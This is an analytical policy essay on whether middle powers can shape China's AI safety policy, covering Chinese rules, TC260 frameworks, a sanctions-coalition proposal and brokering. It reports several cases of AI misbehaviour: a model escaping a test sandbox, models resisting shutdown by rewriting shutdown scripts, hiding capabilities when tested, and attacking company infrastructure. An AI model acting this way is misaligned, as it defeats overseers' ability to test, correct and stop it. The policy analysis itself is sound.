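# Whether Other Countries Can Influence China's AI Safety Policy

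## The countries, the terms and China's AI safety rules

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A model that can help someone attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus can help a user in any country. Chinese developers have also promoted open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify. Other countries therefore face much of the danger, but their governments make few of the decisions about it. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether these governments, alone or together, can change what China does about AI safety. Some would try to do so through markets and chip supplies, others would use persuasion and mediation, and others doubt that Beijing would change its policy at all for countries of that size.

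An incident in August 2026 illustrates these governments' position. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Staff at the institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, could see and report the problem, but the company that could fix it answers to regulators in Beijing.

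### Which countries count as middle powers

Countries outside the two AI superpowers are usually called "middle powers", but scholars have never agreed on what the term means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists definitions based on military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or whether a country's own diplomats call it one. Writers on AI have mostly used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that definition because it would miss much of the current lawmaking. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7.

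They instead define an AI middle power by its position. It hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The European Union qualifies as a bloc. For China, control over supply is another source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce advanced chips, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, describe how the Dutch government restricted their export to China under American pressure.

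Deciding whether a country "hosts no frontier developer" requires a threshold. Schwab and colleagues use the one in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and they rely on outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold on estimated compute. France's status therefore depends on an estimate, and one large training run could change it. This matters less than it might seem for influence over China, because even with a frontier developer, France would have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

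### Who makes the policy in China

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that it covers national security, whether a technology works properly, and whether its users are secure. A Chinese document on "AI *anquan*" may therefore deal with censorship, hackers, or loss of control, the specialists' term for machines that people can no longer correct or stop. The China Media Project, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), called key parts of the Chinese state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The narrower part of *anquan* that affects other countries' safety is what the state does to prevent severe harm from misuse of AI or loss of control. Political control of what chatbots say is a separate matter, even where one regulation covers both.

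Five bodies matter most.

- The Communist Party leadership sets the direction; Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the main binding rules and guides the standards committee TC260 in its work on AI risk.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees technical standards, nearly 200 of them for AI by August 2026, as 闫 reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).
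- The Ministry of Science and Technology is, with the Cyberspace Administration, one of the two leading enforcers in the account that *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* gives.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has become a public voice for the planned AI law.

Their mandates overlap, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that this will slow even talks between Beijing and Washington. An outsider who persuades one of these bodies still has to persuade the others. Foreign AI safety institutes also deal with a newer organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose main job is to represent China in international discussions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no sign that CnAISDA was structured to test frontier models itself.

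### What the binding rules cover

China governs AI through separate regulations that each target one kind of product or harm, rather than through a general AI law. These regulations are based on broader statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and let regulators fine companies for violations. Qiao-Franco and van Beek list the main ones: provisions on recommendation algorithms (2021), provisions on deepfakes and other synthetic media (2022), and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023).

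The Interim Measures are the closest thing to a licensing system for large models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A company whose public AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register the model with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. To pass, it must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is transparent and reliable enough. A national standard of April 2025 turns those aims into tests, with numerical thresholds, for 31 kinds of risk in content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service.

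China requires assessment before release, which most countries do not. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU. But on this description, a company could pass the Chinese assessment without checking whether its model can help design a pathogen.

The newer rules mostly follow the same pattern. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors drove enforcement in 2026. A regulation on AI "companions" requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and publishes regular briefs on Chinese policy. In October 2025, legislators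 added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, promising better risk monitoring and safety oversight. But the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding obligations.

Two recent documents come closer to addressing the risks that worry other governments. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. But these are guidelines, and The Straits Times' account of them mentions no penalty or test that an agent must pass.

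The other document comes from the Supreme People's Court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe. In time this could push companies to test, because a developer that never looked for a danger would struggle to argue that it took care. But a court acts after the harm has happened, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

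None of this appears to require developers to test before release whether a frontier model could help build a weapon or slip out of control. Zhang and colleagues judge that existing measures mainly address content and security harms, and their central recommendation is that regulators start requiring evaluations for catastrophic risk. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, similarly said in an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations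 around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes regulators as still focused on information security and content, and laboratories as treating safety as a compliance matter.

Zhang and colleagues read the same facts more hopefully. The registration system, the assessment before launch and the numerical thresholds already exist. A regulator who wanted to know about bioweapons or self-replication could add those tests to the checks that companies already have to pass. That would be a much smaller step for Beijing than for a government starting from nothing, and it is an obvious request for outsiders to make.

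### The frameworks on catastrophic risk

China's official texts on extreme risks go much further than its rules. Most of them come from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Zhang and colleagues class the framework as non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead uses TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence.

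In the first edition, TC260 said that loss of control could not be ruled out. A future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In the 2025 edition, TC260 added that this might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also covered the misuse of open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the countermeasures "unsatisfying" because they only called for stronger assessment of flaws in these models, but considered TC260's acknowledgement of the risk a significant development.

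Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The committee writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The first edition imagined a future system, while the third cites industry reports about existing models. According to these reports, some models refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and hid what they could do, or broke out of the test environment into real systems to get a better score. The committee also calls for work on shared international rules for catastrophic risks, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization,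 the intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, as a platform for cooperation.

Quoted alone, those passages can seem more important than they are. The same document makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and says regulators should be tolerant of new technology. It lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, as a threat to the supply of chips and software. The document is also only a framework, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

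Other parts of the state have also addressed AI safety without imposing duties. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in September 2025 TC260 issued a guide to handling such incidents that sets four levels of severity. TC260 has also set up an AI Safety Working Group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and a state-backed testing institution has expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on a state-led benchmark that covers more ordinary risks, including data leaks and hallucinations. The boldest proposals came from a report by the World Internet Conference, a body close to the Cyberspace Administration. The report proposed international emergency protocols under which developers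 would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before release. A second version followed in July 2025 with more on misuse in "frontier fields". According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek did not sign the second version, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed earlier international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

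China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, but for only nine at or before launch. That is very few, though the figure somewhat overstates the neglect. Companies may test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly did for self-replication and hacking, and a count that goes back to 2021 presumably includes many models too weak to be dangerous.

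Chinese developers may now be changing how they release their most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk around the start of December, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another developer, left some capabilities out of the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Both companies took these steps on their own initiative.

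### The law still to come

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, announced that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that, besides the general law, the plan includes legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system. Caixin noted that China still had no unified national AI law, and did not report a draft or a date.

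Officials have promised this before. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both said that a draft AI law would go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the government then gave priority to more pressing economic problems. In 2026, officials pledged to move faster at least four times, including the November announcement. The justice minister spoke in March of faster research into AI legislation. On 31 July a spokesman for the planning agency promised to speed up the lawmaking itself, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported, and in August a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that research was accelerating.

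The phrase "life cycle" also settles little, because the 2025 standard behind the Interim Measures already covers content and consumer harms from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. The more important questions are which risks the new standards will name and whether developers will have to comply with them. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Nanjing University and, in October 2026, Zhejiang University have written their own drafts, none of which has official force. The official text does seem open to change, so the next year or two is a better time than most for anyone, Chinese or foreign, to push for a testing duty in it.

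### What would count as influence

Other countries have influenced China's AI safety policy if China's rules, its institutions or the conduct of its companies have changed, and would not have changed without those countries' actions. Both conditions are hard to meet.

Between 2024 and 2026, TC260 went from mentioning loss of control as a possibility to describing actual cases of models that resisted shutdown. Throughout that period, there seem to have been no binding duties to test for loss of control. Even if a foreign scientist had persuaded the committee to add all of this language, only the wording would have changed, and a country exposed to Chinese models would not yet be any safer.

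Wording can still turn into law, as the regulation on AI companions shows. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces it to a scandal abroad. Chinese policy circles kept citing the case of Character.ai, an American chatbot company, although China had seen no comparably publicised incident. TC260 then included emotional dependence on human-like AI in its 2025 framework, and draft rules addressing the concern followed, then a final regulation. A new phrase in a framework is therefore worth following up, and it counts as influence once it leads to a rule, a budget or a refused release. The companion rules would still fail the second half of the test for middle-power influence, because Chinese officials learned of the case from the news and no foreign government did anything to bring the rules about.

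The second half, "would not have changed without", is likely to be hard to establish for most claims of influence. MiniMax, for example, said that in its own tests M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. That was reason enough for caution, so its decision to hold back parts of the model is weak evidence that foreign alarm about open-weight models had any influence. Better evidence would be an official or executive naming a foreign rule as the reason, a Chinese text that copies a foreign one, or a change made by companies that sell abroad but not by those that sell only at home.

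American influence also makes it harder to tell what other countries have achieved. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, as Chan reported in *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). If China later requires its companies to report such incidents because of that mechanism, the outside influence will have been American, unless a third country brought the two sides together or designed the mechanism. A country can also influence Chinese policy in a way that makes everyone slightly less safe, for example if its pressure leads China to close its laboratories to foreign researchers.

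## The case for economic pressure on both superpowers

The most forceful plan for changing China's AI policy would put the same pressure on the United States. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from the London AI company Conjecture and the non-profit campaign group ControlAI, proposes that no country should build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement, restrict trade in AI goods with every country outside it, and raise the penalties until both superpowers accepted inspections. The agreement could start without the United States or China. By contrast, the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the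 two countries would lead.

### The race the authors expect

The reason for such drastic measures is a forecast in the group's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). If AI systems could do the parts of AI research that now slow it down, the country with the AI that was best at research would improve its AI fastest, which would make that AI even better at research. The country's lead would keep growing until it had overwhelming military superiority over everyone else. Nuclear rivals can coexist because each can destroy the other, but the paper predicts no such balance here.

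They expect the superpowers to race for this prize unless an international agreement prevents it, and they predict that the race would end in one of three ways: one superpower permanently dominates the world, a country that is falling behind attacks the leader while it still can, or the AI escapes human control and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. They could try to build frontier AI themselves, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no coalition of them could match the superpowers' spending. Reed (2026) reports an estimate of about $500 billion over four years for a joint project by allied democracies. The G7 countries other than the United States could perhaps afford that, but they would be borrowing for a speculative venture with no business case. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold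 parts of the chip supply chain. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that this would only delay the superpowers, who would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years".

### The Vassal's Wager

The remaining option is to side with one superpower and hope that it wins. The authors call this the "Vassal's Wager" and think it is a bad bet because four things must go right. The patron must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that it no longer needs and that cannot resist. Even if each step had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed only about 24% of the time.

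A recent episode shows a milder form of this dependence. In June 2026, according to Brookings, an American directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including customers in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls.

Other analysts think aligning with a superpower can be a reasonable choice. Chatham House describes states that commit fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers should use the leverage they have now to ensure that a future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. The disagreement depends mostly on how far AI will advance. If progress levels off, the superpower will still need its partners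 and they can still leave, as in any other alliance. Aligning with a superpower looks reckless only if the winner of the AI race no longer needs partners. The authors admit that they cannot forecast a plateau in detail, but they expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage in that case too, as foreign companies automate their economies.

### How the agreement would work

Members would first accept limits on their own AI development. These limits come from a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The draft would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. It provides for monitoring AI chips, restricting some research, and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, verifying compliance among states that do not trust each other.

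To press other countries to join, coalition members would apply comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Joining would therefore bring a commercial benefit from the start that would grow with each new member. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for treaties that restrict trade.

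The agreement would also list specific kinds of AI research that no country may carry out, called red lines, and set a penalty for each. Penalties would begin with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. If a Chinese company started to automate a forbidden stage of AI research, every member would impose the matching penalty together. China has used trade to punish single countries, including Australia and Lithuania, but here it would have to spread its retaliation across the whole coalition. The coalition would publish its red lines and penalties in advance, so Beijing would know the penalty for crossing a line before deciding whether to do so.

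The last step is the use of force. Members would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, which the United Nations Charter allows against armed attack. MIRI's draft similarly acknowledges a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

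This part of the plan is in some tension with the earlier paper, which argued that nuclear threats against AI programmes would deter poorly because the red lines would be unclear and the only response would be catastrophic. Published red lines and graduated penalties solve much of that problem, but the most severe penalty members threaten would still be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

### Which countries could bring it into force

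The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, governments could sign to show each other that they were willing to take part, without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on the superpowers and low enough to reach without them.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, so signatories would need a combined output of about $25.3 trillion. The Indian brokerage Upstox (2026) gives the IMF's figures as $32.4 trillion for the United States and $20.9 trillion for China, which leaves about $73 trillion for all other countries. Signatories would need roughly a third of that. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so they would also need a combined population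 of about 1.66 billion, or a quarter of the people outside the two superpowers.

The table below applies both tests to six possible coalitions. It uses rounded population figures and Gallup's rough figure of 18% for the European Union's share of world GDP. GDP for most countries below the top six comes from *Largest economies in the world* (2026). Those numbers match an earlier IMF edition, so their shares are calculated from that edition's world total, which is $123.6 trillion according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

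| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Thresholds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 without the US (six countries) | 18% | 5% | Neither |
| G20 countries in the OECD, without the US (ten countries) | 24% | 9% | GDP only |
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | GDP only |
| The same group with Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines | 35% | 21% | Both |
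| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Both |
| India, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Turkey | 21% | 30% | Both |

The population threshold is harder to meet than the GDP threshold. The rich democracies easily have enough GDP but less than half the people they need. CEPS's *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and why this has become a global necessity* (2026) considers building a general coalition of middle powers from the OECD members of the G7 or the G20, but neither group would bring this agreement into force. India alone has nearly 18% of the world's people, so the EU and India together could bring it into force. Without India, the rich democracies would have to recruit several large developing countries, and losing any one of the five in the table would put the coalition below 20%. CEPS calls India and Brazil "key swing states" in BRICS, which also includes China.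 Measuring GDP by purchasing power would give India more weight and Europe less.

Reaching the threshold would not guarantee much leverage over China. The EU and India would bring in the Netherlands and its chip-making machines, but not Taiwan or South Korea. A country's share of world output is also a poor measure of how much it trades with China.

### When a superpower would gain by joining

Under the proposal, the first 20% is not expected to stop anyone, but the coalition is expected to grow as trade restrictions make membership more attractive. Eventually, the rivalry between the superpowers would help the coalition, because either one could badly damage the other by joining and adding its own economy to the sanctions. The last holdout would face isolation from almost the whole world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the related assumption that a pause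 must go against a state's self-interest.

A simplified calculation shows what the tipping point requires of China. Suppose Beijing gives a value of zero to the outcomes it fears most, such as American dominance or loss of control. Let $W$ be the value of winning the race, $p$ its chance of doing so safely, and $k$ the cost of the coalition's penalties if it stays out. Let $S$ be the value of a world in which both superpowers have stopped, and $q$ the chance that the United States would in fact stop once China had joined. Staying out is then worth $pW - k$ and joining is worth $qS$, so China gains by joining when

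$$qS + k > pW.$$

The case for pressure is strongest if Beijing thinks it is losing, because $p$ is then small. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that Chinese military planners who expected an American superintelligence would have to choose between permanent subordination and an attack on American data centres or chip plants. A coalition that could stop Washington would give them a far safer option. But this is an outsider's reasoning about what Chinese planners would think, and it assumes they accept the winner-takes-all forecast. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth would have less to fear from an American lead, and would resent giving up profitable research. A halt would also cost Chinese companies a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has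 announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

The weakest link is probably $q$. If China joined and the United States carried on, China would have given up its programme and got the outcome it feared most. Beijing would have to believe that countries such as Japan and Britain, which depend on Washington for their defence, would keep sanctions on the United States. It would also need a reliable way to check that American laboratories had stopped. The two superpowers could reduce the danger by joining on the same day, but that would require the kind of deal between them that the plan is meant to avoid.

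The early penalties would also affect the two countries differently. Restrictions on AI services would cost American companies subscription income, but people abroad could keep running open-weight Chinese models they had already downloaded. China already faces export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, so new controls would add less pressure. That leaves open how much its AI industry still depends on foreign supplies, but the coalition might have to escalate to broad sanctions or embargoes before $k$ was large enough to matter.

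### Why the authors want to start early

The longer the coalition waits, the harder it becomes to change either superpower's decision. Export controls hurt the superpowers less as they build their own supply chains, and each may grow more confident of winning as AI research becomes more automated. Suppose Beijing valued victory at 100, a joint halt at 60 and defeat at 0, and thought the coalition had a 20% chance of stopping the United States. If Beijing put its own chance of winning at 30%, penalties would have to exceed 18 on the same scale to change its decision. If it put that chance at 60%, they would have to exceed 48.

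According to the coalition plan, diplomatic and economic pressure alone may be enough if countries act early, but even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. When a critic raised the same problem, a co-author replied that it would be surprising if the coalition came together fast enough never to need its deterrent measures. If the coalition formed too slowly for that, sanctions might slow the superpowers' programmes while members prepared a military deterrent. The co-author also conceded that the first version of the plan did not deal with American pressure on members one at a time. Leicht, a critic of the plan, sees great rewards for defection and calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*.

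The early period may already be ending, because the signs of recursive self-improvement that TC260 described in September 2026 are close to the process that the economic pressure was meant to prevent.

Campaigners are still trying to persuade individual legislators. ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and more than 110 in Britain supported its campaign. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere. ControlAI helped to write the plan, but its public request to Canada is milder. Its *Campaign Statement* asks the country to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban and does not threaten sanctions. A coalition also needs a government willing to go first. Alfour, a co-author of the plan, thinks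 a single G20 country could once have made a ban its own priority, but finds such leadership hard to imagine now.

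## The case for persuasion and brokering

A country that wants to persuade China rather than punish it does not need partners with a fifth of world output. Singapore, with about six million people, has brought researchers from Huawei, Alibaba and a Chinese state institute together with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who favour this approach assume that Beijing has its own reasons to fear dangerous AI. But Beijing may lack the knowledge to act on that fear, a place to discuss it with Washington, or a way to tell whether Washington is keeping its word. A middle power could help with any of these.

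### Science, meeting places and checks

Work on shared knowledge has gone furthest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out the common ground among more than 100 participants from 13 countries, whom Singapore hosted in May. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to stop people retraining open-weight models for harmful uses. It also gives examples of "areas of mutual interest", which are work that a developer can share with a competitor while giving up little. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), gave the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information.

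The list of contributors includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The list includes no American government agency. CAICT tests Chinese models and published the Chinese companies' safety commitments of December 2024, so it could bring a method agreed in Singapore into Chinese testing without a new law or US government approval. But the document covers only research, not policy, and is not binding.

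Third countries have also hosted talks. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Scientists from both countries meet unofficially in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the statements these meetings produced. One, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated action, and the other, from Beijing, proposed red lines against AI that copies itself autonomously or deceives regulators. People at such meetings do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas without committing anyone, but their governments can also ignore the result.

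In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks countries on good terms with both the United States and China could help them reach a common understanding of the risks, as Singapore has done on cybersecurity. China has some incentive to take part. The Carnegie Endowment judges that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a global role.

Checking commitments is the most ambitious of these services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the shortage of ways to check compliance is already lowering safety standards. Technology lobbyists in Washington argued that strict rules would give America's lead to China. The Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. If a checker could show each government that the other was also holding back, both would have one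 less excuse for weaker rules.

### Why opaque systems might need a broker

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) offers a theory of why such a checker could become powerful. A large model's output depends on billions of learned numbers, so even someone who has all of them may be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. One image classifier mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Tools for explaining a model's decisions mostly produce plausible reasons after the fact, and different tools can give contradictory reasons for the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret.

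Regulators who cannot inspect a model's reasoning rely on procedures such as certificates, audits and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators can approve a medicine based on clinical trials without fully knowing how it works. Authority then moves from the engineers who built the system to whoever runs the procedures. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises, and neither has much reason to trust a certificate from the other. A third country with technical skill and working relations with both might issue a certificate that both would accept.

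Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies three. South Korea delays taking sides. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. After the United States restricted exports of chip equipment in 2022, Seoul won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with each power issue by issue, helped by its undersea cables, data centres and AI governance framework, which it has updated since 2019. India tries to change what the debate is about, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to move discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

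This evidence is too limited to support the theory. South Korea was bargaining for its own companies, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers. India influenced the wording of later negotiations. Singapore comes closest to brokering, but Tran gives no example of it certifying anything between the two rivals. None of the three cases includes a change in Chinese policy. Tran acknowledges that the paper does not set out a full causal theory.

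Opacity is also a problem for auditors. If nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does, a certificate from Singapore can only record how it behaved in Singapore's tests. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a panel in New Delhi where Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared the task to aviation, in which authorities set the distance between aircraft on a runway after extensive research, testing and simulation. AI testers have much less research of this kind to draw on.

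### Topics that rivals can work on together

Even a willing host has to find a subject that neither side considers too sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research against four dangers. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a saboteur an opening. The ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements, because they come from the researchers' reasoning and past cases.

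Bucknall and colleagues considered verification one of the two easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. A method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model confirms a claim the company has already made, and it doesn't improve anyone's model. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which worked on a similar principle, countries let others fly over and observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival could still hide a flaw in a jointly built method and use it later to fake compliance, so they suggest developing the method in public and paying people who find flaws.

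Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", were the other easier area, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier, since computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models. Evaluations are risky because developers can improve their products with the same techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" is useful in tests, and some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions.

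The researchers also looked at the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations in the early 1960s, and the two countries later tested verification methods together. These examples show that bitter rivals can cooperate on safety, but the superpowers did so without a broker. Their account of US-China relations on AI ends in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

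### Where Chinese and American documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between China and the United States in existing documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. Researchers fluent in both languages sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy tool each discussed. Two authors then independently rated how closely the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

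| Agreement | Risks | Policy tools |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
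| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on fairly uncontroversial topics. The American documents treat outside audits, the service a broker would offer, as desirable, while the Chinese ones treat them as an option for companies that lack their own testers. Agreement on dangerous capabilities is also weaker than the rating suggests. A Chinese draft standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped it. CAICT's benchmark classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

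The study is out of date for both countries. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The following month Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety" (quoted by RUSI). The Chinese documents predate all three editions of TC260's framework, so the study probably understates China's current concern about loss of control.

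### A joint test in a third country

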